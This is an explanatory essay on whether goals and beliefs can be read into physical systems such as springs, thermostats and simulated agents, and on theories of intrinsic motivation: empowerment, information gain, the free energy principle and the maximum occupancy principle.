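The spring's motion doesn't determine which cost it minimises, because the cost depends on how much of the motion the observer attributes to control. If the observer attributes half to control and half to physics, with a = −½ and k = ½, the cost is ¾x² + u². If the observer attributes all of it to physics, the controller does nothing and minimises u² alone. In the house, somebody could unplug the heater to see how the temperature changes without control.

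### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with rewards in place of costs. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published the field's first algorithms in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Different nonzero rewards can also make the same policy optimal. If the robot with a battery always takes the shortest route to its charger, it may be earning 1 point on arrival, or 100, or losing a point for every step it spends elsewhere. Ng and Russell preferred rewards with small values that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible convention, but the behaviour is also consistent with other rewards.

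Ng, Harada and Russell had already described a family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Each one is made by giving every state s an arbitrary score Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an endless run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The best policy therefore stays the same, even though the rewards for single steps may be completely different.

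These results assume that the system is good at achieving its goals. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, and showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine which reward and planner produced it. Suppose a robot drives away from its charger until the battery dies. It may have a perfect planner and a reward for flat batteries, or a planner that always picks the worst action and a reward for full ones. It may also have no reward, and a planner that produces this behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest combination doesn't help, because degenerate combinations like these are about as simple as any.

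Later work recovers more of the reward by making stronger assumptions. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to τ times the entropy of their actions. In a single choice, such an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the option's reward. If it takes tea 88 per cent of the time and coffee 12 per cent, the reward for tea must be about 2τ higher. In 2021 they showed that an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and τ can recover the reward from the policy, except for any added Φ terms. Watching the same agent under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determines the reward up to a constant.

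The calculation assumes that there is a reward to recover. Any policy π that gives every action some chance is optimal for an agent of this kind if the reward is r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s). For a weighted coin that lands heads 88 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives heads a reward about 2τ higher than tails.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

People attribute beliefs as well as goals to agents, and a well-known theorem seems to show that any good regulator must have something like beliefs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a disturbance, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They called regulation successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy.

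*a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through a small case, with outcomes A, B and C:

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | A | B | C |
| Response 2 | C | A | B |
| Response 3 | B | A | A |

Suppose the three disturbances are equally likely. A regulator meets disturbance 2 with response 2 and disturbance 3 with response 3, but tosses a coin between responses 1 and 2 for disturbance 1. The outcome is A five times in six and C otherwise, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses response 1 for disturbance 1, the outcome is always A and the entropy is zero. Tossing a coin between responses 2 and 3 for disturbance 2 would keep the entropy at zero, since both lead to A. Conant and Ashby rule out such coin tosses as "unnecessarily complex", which leaves only regulators that always give the same response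 to the same disturbance.

The theorem proves only that the simplest of the best regulators responds to the system by a fixed rule. That rule may ignore the system. If response 3 led to A in every column, the best regulator could give response 3 every time, and nobody could learn anything about the disturbance by watching the regulator. The theorem's criterion of success, low entropy, is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F meets it.

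Conant and Ashby went much further, concluding that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth objects that people usually make a model to reconstruct the values of a system's variables, and he calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He proves a modified theorem in which an information bottleneck forces the regulator to build a real model. Roughly, the regulator has to compress what it observes before it knows what it will need the information for. Unlike a thermostat, an animal is in that position when it explores a valley before it knows whether it will be hungry, thirsty or chased.

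### Reading beliefs into physical states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced interpretation maps to define when a physical state amounts to a belief. Such a map assigns each internal state of a system a set of probabilities for something outside the system. The map is consistent if the probabilities change as Bayes' theorem requires whenever an input changes the state.

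One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 on one kind of input and down by 1 on the other. A bead that people push one notch right or left along a wire would do. An observer can read the bead as weighing two hypotheses, that three quarters of the pushes go right or that three quarters go left. With the bead at position k, the probability of the first hypothesis is

3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ),

which is 50 per cent at position 0, 75 per cent at 1 and 90 per cent at 2. This is consistent. At position 1 the odds are 3 to 1, and a further push to the right is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Bayes' theorem raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, exactly what the map assigns to position 2.

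Other maps from position to belief fit the same bead. If the two hypotheses are that 60 per cent of pushes go right and that 60 per cent go left, position 2 means 69 per cent confidence in the first. The map depends only on how the bead moves, not on who is pushing it, so the beliefs can be consistent but false. For example, if a child pushes the bead right and left in strict alternation, both hypotheses are wrong.

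Requiring consistency excludes some systems. If a machine has finitely many states and noise makes every change of state possible, only trivial interpretations remain. Thermal noise makes many unlikely changes possible in real devices and cells, so the exact definition suits idealised machines better.

Interpretation maps also connect to a result from control theory, the internal model principle. Under certain assumptions, a controller that keeps cancelling some class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that steadies a ship against a regular swell must contain something that oscillates in time with the waves. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever the principle guarantees such a model, an observer can also interpret the controller as holding beliefs.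 These beliefs follow the disturbance over time, but observations never change them. The principle also needs strong assumptions. One is that the controller has access to the full state of the system it controls, and Baltieri and colleagues found another hard to justify.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) did not make those assumptions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They model beliefs as sets of possibilities, without probabilities. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting combination, the agent and environment stay in the good set forever.

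A thermostat with one switch illustrates the theorem. Each minute the room warms by 1 degree if the heater is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater off at 21 degrees, turns it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The temperature runs 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. In this cycle the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, and off only when it is at 20 or 21, so the observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

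These beliefs change consistently with the evidence. Starting from "on", a minute of heating leaves the room at 20 or 21. If the sensor reports 21, the heater turns off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes that reading. The definition lets an agent forget details, provided that it never rules out anything consistent with its evidence. Virgo and colleagues proved that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, as always correctly believing that its goal is met. The same holds for an organism that regulates its own temperature, whose beliefs are also about its surroundings.

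The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so gets a single belief that never changes, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial, in contrast to a model of a detective, whose beliefs change with every witness and clue. They do not yet have a measure of where a system falls between the two. They also stress that the observer decides where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do and how it is doing it. Similarly, the observer of the spring decided how much of its motion was control.

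### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended interpretation maps to cover goals as well as beliefs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from its sensors. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a POMDP. The interpretation must map the system's states to beliefs that follow Bayes' theorem, and the system's output in each state must be the best action given those beliefs and a reward. The system never receives the reward, which exists only in the interpretation.

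Suppose the bead on the wire operates a gate that is open when the bead is at position 1 or higher and shut otherwise. An open gate earns 1 point if most pushes go right and loses c points if they don't, while a shut gate earns nothing. At position 0 the belief that most pushes go right is 50 per cent, so staying shut is optimal if c is at least 1. At position 1 the belief is 75 per cent, so opening is optimal if c is at most 3. With any penalty from 1 to 3, the gate therefore acts optimally and counts as an agent by this criterion. An observer who instead reads position 1 as a 60 per cent belief needs a penalty from 1 to 1.5. The behaviour constrains only the combination of beliefs and goals, so an observer who attributes more confidence to the gate can also attribute more aversion to mistakes.

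The gate meets the definition exactly, but most people would not, because they don't update their beliefs perfectly or always choose the best action. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these requirements for precision, not as a realistic description of organisms. They also note that an interpretation can attribute actions to a machine that has no outputs.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked what a system's behaviour can reveal without reference to its internal states. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer explains these responses by attributing to the system a belief about its environment and an event that counts as success. The system is optimal if no other policy makes success more likely to happen at least once.

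The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proves that a system is the unique best solution to some problem of this kind exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, an observer can attribute to the system the belief that a single departure from it leads to "doom", a condition in which success never comes. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of other behaviours and at least one of those must do as well. McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a no-go theorem. Even a clockwork toy meets the criterion, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to identify agents by a special pattern of behaviour.

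Optimal behaviour can also give a misleading picture of a system's beliefs. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step and moving to world X. If it fails, it moves to world Y. It can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since only one success matters, the best policy is always to choose B. An observer might conclude that the system is convinced it is in Y, although the odds are nine to one that it is in X.

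### Ways to tighten the test

The doom construction is a poor explanation because the attributed goal contains a complete copy of the behaviour it is meant to explain. One remedy is to accept only goals that are simpler to describe than the behaviour. This also excludes the spring, because "minimise x² + u²" is no shorter than "u = −x", and the proportional thermostat for the same reason. A chess program still qualifies, because "win" is far shorter than a list of replies to every position.

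Saying that a chess program has the goal of winning predicts none of its moves until somebody adds the rules of chess and a procedure for finding good moves. The goal, rules and procedure together are one description of the program's behaviour, so they can't be shorter than the shortest description of it. The goal gives a shorter description only if the observer doesn't count the rules and procedure. Leaving them out may be fair if the same procedure explains many different systems, but then the result depends on which other systems the observer has in mind. A test based on simplicity would also include some things that nobody calls agents. Light passing from air into water bends along the quickest path between two points, and this one short rule predicts how it bends through a lens of any shape.

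Engineers usually restrict the cost function so that deviations never reduce the cost and effort always increases it. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) uses this restriction when it fits a controller to examples of expert behaviour, because controllers that satisfy it are stable and robust. With one variable, the restriction requires that k² − 2ak is not negative. A thermostat wired backwards, with u = ½x, adds heat when the room is too warm. In the same house, its k² − 2ak is −0.75, so it fails this test. With several variables, there are more ways to fail, and *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives conditions under which a cost exists.

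But the restriction separates good controllers from bad ones rather than agents from non-agents. Suppose a pole falls away from upright according to dx/dt = x + u, and a person balances it with u = −kx. Any k above 1 keeps the pole up, but only a k of 2 or more is optimal for an allowed cost. A person who balances it a little weakly, with k = 1.5, therefore fails the test, while the spring passes.

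Another restriction would admit only goals that concern the system's own survival. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists, in line with theories that put metabolic self-maintenance first. This would rule out reaching the bottom of the bowl as a goal for the ball, and keeping the room at 20 degrees as a goal for the thermostat, because neither system needs those conditions to exist. But a rock stays in this good set for a very long time by doing nothing. To exclude it, we would also have to require that the regulation be non-trivial, and there is no agreed measure of that.

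Intervening on the system is more informative. Suppose someone removes the insulation, so that the house now follows dx/dt = −2x + u. A system that minimised 8x² + u² would weaken its response to about u = −1.46x, because the house now corrects more of the error by itself. The thermostat keeps to u = −2x, which in this house is optimal for 12x² + u². No single cost of this form explains its behaviour in both houses. Cao and colleagues also compared environments in this way to recover rewards more fully, and causal tests of agency build on the same idea.

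An observer can still keep the original goal by attributing a false belief to the system. If the thermostat is interpreted as minimising 8x² + u² and being certain that the insulation is still there, u = −2x is optimal. Temperature readings can't refute this interpretation, because any that contradict the attributed model are impossible under it, and the definition of a consistent interpretation places no condition on impossible readings. Testing more inputs doesn't help either, since the observer in McGregor and colleagues' theorem already knows the response to all of them. The intervention is evidence against the goal only if the observer has agreed beforehand on what the system may believe.

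Daniel Dennett judges attributions of goals and beliefs by their usefulness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the worry that thermometers would have beliefs if being interpretable as a believer were enough. Dennett replies that the interpretation must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework has no way to rank attributions by usefulness. They suspect that one could be found by considering limits on memory and computation, which change what counts as optimal. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits to get home, but can't remember whether she has already passed one. No fixed rule will ever get her home, but tossing a coin at each exit will succeed a quarter of the time. The best policy for drivers without memory is therefore random, so a uniquely optimal policy need not be deterministic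 once memory is limited.

In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 15), Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical systems. If those equations explain its swimming as well as the biologists' description does, the bacterium has no better claim to goals than the thermostat by Dennett's standard of usefulness. Barandiaran and colleagues could still count it as an agent, because their criterion of self-maintenance doesn't depend on how best to predict its swimming.

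## Can a system's motives be its own?

A system's goals aren't its own just because an observer can describe it as having them, since an observer can describe even a doorstop that way. Theories of intrinsic motivation focus instead on where a motive comes from. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the term "intrinsic motivation" to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward.

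Hull's drive theory could explain this only if the monkeys had learned to associate exploring with food or safety. Most psychologists rejected that explanation, and Singh and colleagues give two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the association. And a signal for food loses its appeal when food stops following it, but exploring remains appealing. Under some conditions hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one.

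Curiosity seems to be a motive in its own right. But people who call it intrinsic may mean that it is internal, that it depends on the system's policy, or that nobody designed it.

A motive is *internal* if something inside the system produces the signal behind it. Every motive an animal has meets this definition, since sugar on the tongue is rewarding only once the brain registers it. A thermostat also meets it, because it computes its own error. The definition doesn't separate curiosity from hunger either, because the puzzles Harlow gave his monkeys were outside the animals, just as food would have been.

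A motive is *policy-dependent* if its reward changes when the system's way of acting changes. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic reward this way in their review. Their simplest example is r = −ln π(a | s), which makes an action more rewarding the less often the agent takes it. If a robot goes north 90 per cent of the time and south 10 per cent, the reward is 0.11 for going north and 2.30 for going south. Going south more often would reduce its reward, so the robot can't settle on one best action. By this definition hunger is extrinsic, because the value of a meal depends on the state of the body, not on how often the animal chooses to eat. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) used a wider definition that also includes rewards based on how probable an event is, whatever the agent's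 policy.

Neither definition depends on who chose the reward. An engineer could give a robot vacuum cleaner the reward −ln π(a | s) in one line of code, and by both definitions it would then have an intrinsic motive to vary its route.

### Evolution as a source of rewards

A motive is *undesigned* if nobody put it there. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a motive of one's own. The work of Singh and colleagues makes it hard to maintain that organisms have undesigned motives and machines don't, as the definition seems to imply.

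They treat an animal's rewards as something that evolution selects. Let r be the reward function that an agent learns from, h its whole life, and F(h) its fitness, such as the number of its offspring. The best reward function is

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

the r that gives the highest average fitness over lives in many environments. The agent never receives F. It learns from r, and the r that leads to the most offspring may reward other things as well.

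In one experiment, a simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it is standing on it, but it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, because they came to expect worms where they had found them before and got stuck. Birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. This curiosity made up for the flaw in the birds' planning, and they averaged 408.7 worms.

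Another experiment produced something like play. Agents spent 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, which held no food for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized a hungry agent by only 0.01 when one box was opening and the other was open, and by 0.05 at most other times. Agents with this reward opened the boxes even when they were empty, so they had already learned how to open them by the time food appeared.

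Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded activity leads to reproductive success. Sex leads to it more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors of it.

If a real bird's curiosity is its own because selection produced it, there is a similar case for calling the simulated bird's curiosity its own, since it also came out of a search over reward functions. Singh and colleagues did decide that worms would count as fitness and that novelty would be among the ingredients for the search to weigh, whereas nobody made such decisions for real birds. But this difference concerns only the history of the motive. If an engineer typed the same two weights into another simulated bird, it would work in exactly the same way.

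People have also chosen the motives of some animals. Breeders selected border collies for their eagerness to herd, and it would be strange to say that this eagerness belongs to the dog any less than a wolf's eagerness to hunt belongs to the wolf. The absence of a designer therefore doesn't separate organisms from machines, unless one accepts that some dogs' motives are not their own.

### Influence and knowledge

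A different approach is to look for motives that come from being an agent at all, whatever the agent's history. Anything that acts and observes has some degree of influence over what it will observe next. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed this influence as a motive and called it *empowerment*. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as

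𝓔 = max I(A; O),

where A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the actions.

Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, its wheels never slip, and it observes only which square it is on. Its empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach.

| Position | Squares within one step | Empowerment (bits) | Squares within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
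|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the corner, a robot that chose its five actions equally often would stay where it was three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, which the robot reaches by choosing its actions so that it ends up on each of the three possible squares equally often.

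Because it is a maximum, empowerment measures the influence an agent could have. A robot sitting still in the middle of an open floor has the full 2.32 bits. Empowerment therefore doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so somebody could write the correct number on every square before the robot arrived. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite empowerment as an example of an intrinsic reward, but by their definition this original form is extrinsic.

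*Information gain* rewards an agent for learning about its surroundings. If X is something the agent is uncertain about and O is an observation, the expected gain is their mutual information, I(X; O) = H(X) − H(X | O). *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) uses a small world in which food comes and goes at two opposite corners of a grid. An agent can tell whether a corner has food only by standing there, so looking from anywhere else has an expected gain of zero. Visiting a corner has an expected gain of 1 bit if the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of food there, but only 0.47 bits if it is already 90 per cent sure.

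### Free energy

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of states. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so being on land is improbable for it. The *surprise* of an observation o is −ln p(o), which is large when o is improbable. Surprise is often too hard to compute, so the theory uses *free energy*, which is never less than surprise and which an agent can compute from its own model of the world. An agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its observations, or by acting to make its observations fit its model. The resulting theory of action is called active inference.

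An active inference agent chooses between policies by estimating the free energy each will lead to. Kiefer gives one form of this expected free energy as

G = D(Q(o) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(o | s)].

The first term, risk, is the distance between the observations the agent predicts, Q, and the ones it prefers, P. It equals Σ Q log₂(Q/P), which is zero when the two match. The second term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the true state of the world.

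Suppose an agent prefers its thermometer to read "warm" nine times in ten and "cold" the rest of the time, and can choose between three rooms.

| Room | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm, with a working thermometer | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Warm nine times in ten, with a working thermometer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer reads "warm" nine times in ten at random | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

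The agent chooses the second room. It avoids the broken thermometer because it would learn nothing from the readings. It also avoids the room that is always warm, because it is trying to match its preferred frequencies, not to be warm as often as possible.

An agent's preferences work like the set points in homeostatic models. Kiefer calls them a kind of intrinsic motivation because they are built into the agent, not learned, but he acknowledges that in working models they function much like a reward written by hand. He adds that active inference doesn't require a separate list of preferences, because the model an agent uses for prediction can also define what it prefers.

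### Keeping the future varied

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues dispense with preferences altogether. Their maximum occupancy principle proposes that agents act to make their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. In this view an animal eats so that it can keep moving, and doesn't move in order to eat. The value of a state is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of what happens as a result, and β is the weight on the second kind of variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only suitable measure if three conditions hold. Rarer paths must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the value of a long path must be the sum of the values of its parts. The proof settles how to measure variety, but not whether any animal seeks it.

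The best policy has a simple form when β = 0 and actions have certain outcomes. Each action has a probability proportional to e^(γV(s′)), where s′ is the state it leads to, and V(s) is the natural logarithm of the sum of these terms. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 always faces the same four actions. Three of them leave its situation unchanged and the fourth kills it. A dead agent has only one option forever, so its value is 0 and the fatal action contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum. Therefore

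e^V = 3e^(0.9V) + 1.

The solution is e^V = 59,059, so the agent chooses the fatal action with probability 1 in 59,059. No reward term penalizes death, so the agent avoids it only because dying would end its choices.

The further ahead the agent looks, the better it avoids death. With γ = 0 it takes the fatal action about once in 4 steps, and with γ = 0.5 about once in 11. Even with γ = 0.9 it eventually takes it, after 59,059 steps on average. An agent that earned 1 point for every step it was alive would never take it. The formula only makes transitions to terminal states rare, although Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that an occupancy maximiser excludes them.

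### Four theories as one formula

In their 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues derive all four theories from this value function by changing β and the meaning of "state".

| Theory | Weight β | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Usually 0 or 1 | None |
| Empowerment | Negative | None |
| Information gain | Large and positive | The state is what the agent knows or believes |
| Free energy principle | Large and positive | Adds β ln q(s′), where q is the preferred distribution of states |

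A negative β rewards varied actions with predictable results, which is roughly what having influence means. A large β on belief states rewards an agent for changing its mind in ways it can't predict. The free energy row follows from the definition of D(p ‖ q), the distance between two distributions, because minimising it is the same as maximising H(p) + E[ln q]. An agent that does this spreads itself over many states while staying close to the ones it prefers.

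The formula matches empowerment only approximately. With β = −1 it gives H(A) − H(S′ | A), whereas mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′ | A). The two differ when several actions have the same result. For example, a walled-in robot that can push in four directions or stay still has 2.32 bits of action entropy and a perfectly predictable outcome. The formula therefore gives it 2.32 bits, although its empowerment is zero. The modeller can avoid this by making blocked moves unavailable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do so near walls, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote leave all five actions available everywhere on their grid.

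The entropy of an agent's next belief is also only a rough measure of information gain. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be one of two kinds, and a toss will move its confidence that the coin is the first kind to either 51 or 49 per cent. Its next belief is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent gains only 0.0003 bits of information about which kind of coin it has. The two differ because the entropy depends on how many different beliefs might follow, not on how far apart they are.

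Moreno-Bote and colleagues also emphasise that entropy adds up over time, whereas mutual information doesn't. Imagine a robot on ice that slides left or right at random and then steps back toward the middle. Its first action reveals nothing about where it slides. Once we know where it slid, its second action reveals nothing further. The mutual information between actions and states is therefore zero at each step, but it is 1 bit over the whole path, because anyone who sees the robot step to the right knows it had slid to the left.

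Additivity allows a program to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. Exact empowerment can't be computed this way, so for each state Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to list all 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. Looking ten steps ahead would have required nearly 10 million sequences per state. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that additivity also reflects a form of rationality, since it treats every moment alike. That gives theorists a reason to prefer entropy, but what motivates animals may well be something that isn't additive.

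### What the agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the occupancy principle in several simulated worlds. In one, agents lived in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. The occupancy maximiser roamed through all four rooms when its energy was high and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent that was rewarded for food, and took enough random actions to have the same lifespan, spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved.

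In another simulated world, a mouse that maximised occupancy had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often drew the cat toward it and then ran around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive also lured the cat away, but it went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the occupancy maximiser swung the pole from side to side within the permitted 36 degrees, while the survival agent held it nearly upright.

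A simulated four-legged robot learned to stabilise itself and walk, and sometimes to jump and spin, without any reward for doing so. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had defined its torso touching the ground as a terminal state. Falling over doesn't kill a real robot, which may be able to get up again. The simulated robot's motive to stay on its feet therefore came partly from a rule the researchers chose.

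They also describe a simple form of altruism. An agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, whose position counted as part of the agent's own state. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. However, the agent would treat any other source of random change the same way. If the lever had switched on a screen of random dots instead, the agent would have had the same reason to leave it on.

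*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) tested all three kinds of agent on the pole and in a grid world. The empowerment agent favoured unstable balance points such as the upright pole, where a small push in either direction has a large effect. Both it and the free energy agent kept to a small set of states and actions, while the occupancy maximiser kept exploring. In certain cases, minimising free energy was equivalent to ordinary reward maximisation. The 2024 paper gives an example in which the environment is deterministic and fully visible and the agent discounts the future. Under those conditions, a free energy agent behaves exactly like one that earns 1 point per step for being alive.

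These comparisons measure all three theories by the variety of behaviour they produce, which is what the occupancy principle maximises. Kiefer adds that the agents could see the full state of their world, so the ambiguity term had no effect. He also argues that a complete version of active inference would maximise the entropy of its policies, and so wouldn't settle on a single policy.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote address the point about visibility by using a grid where the agents have to remember or guess where the food is. Their active inference agent preferred all states equally except running out of energy. When it always took the best action, it lived for a long time but stayed near one corner. Adding randomness made it explore more and die sooner. At the setting where the two agents had similar lifespans and similarly varied actions, the occupancy maximiser travelled between the food sources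 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active inference agent.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the discount factor for their occupancy maximiser and set β to 0, although they say it has no parameter to tune. They also acknowledge that the layout favours staying put, because an agent can learn about food only at the corners. They expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a world with more to be uncertain about.

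### People and animals

Moreno-Bote and colleagues collect evidence that animals act even without outside rewards such as food. Monkeys give up some reward for information they can't use, and their midbrain dopamine neurons respond to informative signals as they do to juice. Zebrafish larvae keep swimming even where no place is better than another. Children playing for fun choose harder games than children trying to win. This evidence doesn't favour one theory of intrinsic motivation over another, because all of them predict some exploration.

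In a study of mice in an open arena, dopamine rose at random moments while the mice moved about. When it rose during a movement, such as rearing up, the mouse was more likely to make that movement again, and the movements that followed became more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine might signal how unexpected an action is, as the reward −ln π(a | s) does. The increase in variety fits this suggestion, but any reward would make the mice repeat a movement.

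Moreno-Bote and colleagues also cite two 2023 studies of people. Franziska Brändle and colleagues found that empowerment helps to explain how players explore a creative video game, and Natalie Rens and colleagues reported evidence that people's free choices tend to maximise entropy. These results support different theories, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues list how to tell the theories apart as one of the field's open questions. They suggest designing experiments around the situations in which following each theory would lead to absurd behaviour.

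### Dark rooms, noisy televisions and roulette

An agent that minimises surprise ought to shut itself in a dark room with enough food and water, where nothing unexpected will happen. The usual reply is that animals expect to move around and see things, so a dark room would surprise them. An active inference agent may also leave the room to find out what is outside. But once it knows its surroundings well, only its preferences can give it a reason to leave, so the reply depends on giving the agent preferences for an active life.

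A television that shows random noise can be a problem for agents motivated by information gain. Suppose each picture is one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. Every new picture has 10 bits of entropy, so an agent that seeks unpredictable events will watch forever. An agent that knows the patterns are random learns nothing from them and has no reason to watch. The problem therefore affects agents that can't recognise noise or that use unpredictability as a substitute for learning.

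Occupancy maximisers with a positive β may also be drawn to noise. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement random in one of the four rooms, agents with β = 0.3 spent more or less time there depending on their discount factor. Far-sighted agents tended to stay away because they couldn't reliably get food there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that people also prefer noisy televisions under some conditions. In an experiment published in 2025 by Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues, people searching for rewards kept returning to a highly random region that contained none. A model of novelty-seeking explained their choices better than a model of information-seeking. A theory that predicts this attraction to noise may therefore describe people more accurately, even if the attraction makes it a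 worse guide to how they should act.

An occupancy maximiser would keep returning to a roulette table, leaving only to eat, even though its bets don't affect where the ball lands. With 37 numbers to bet on, the agent has up to 5.21 bits of action entropy per spin, compared with 2.32 bits for walking around a grid.

The roulette table shows that the theory depends on how the modeller counts actions. If a programmer replaces the grid robot's "stay" command with ten commands that all keep it still, the robot's maximum action entropy rises from 2.32 to 3.81 bits. Its empowerment remains 2.32 bits, because the new commands don't take it anywhere new. Empowerment is therefore a better measure of whether an agent's options matter, even if an agent that maximises it has less reason to use them.

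### Why death counts as the end of choice

Kiefer objects that occupancy maximisers avoid death only because of how the modeller divides the world into actions and states. In the simulations, a dead agent stays in one state forever and so produces no entropy. But physically, when an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, which creates much more disorder, so an agent that really maximised entropy ought to find death attractive.

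Suppose that the agent with three safe actions and one fatal one now values state entropy as much as action entropy (β = 1), and that its dead body would move at random between four equally likely arrangements at every step. Being dead is then worth exactly as much as being alive, and the agent chooses the fatal action a quarter of the time. With five arrangements the probability rises to 36 per cent, and a real body can decay in far more than five ways.

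Another modelling choice has the same effect. Many learning algorithms measure the entropy of an agent's actions relative to the maximum its available actions allow. By that measure, a dead agent with one option scores as well as a living agent that uses all four of its options equally, so the agent again chooses death a quarter of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues recognise this and therefore insist on absolute entropy.

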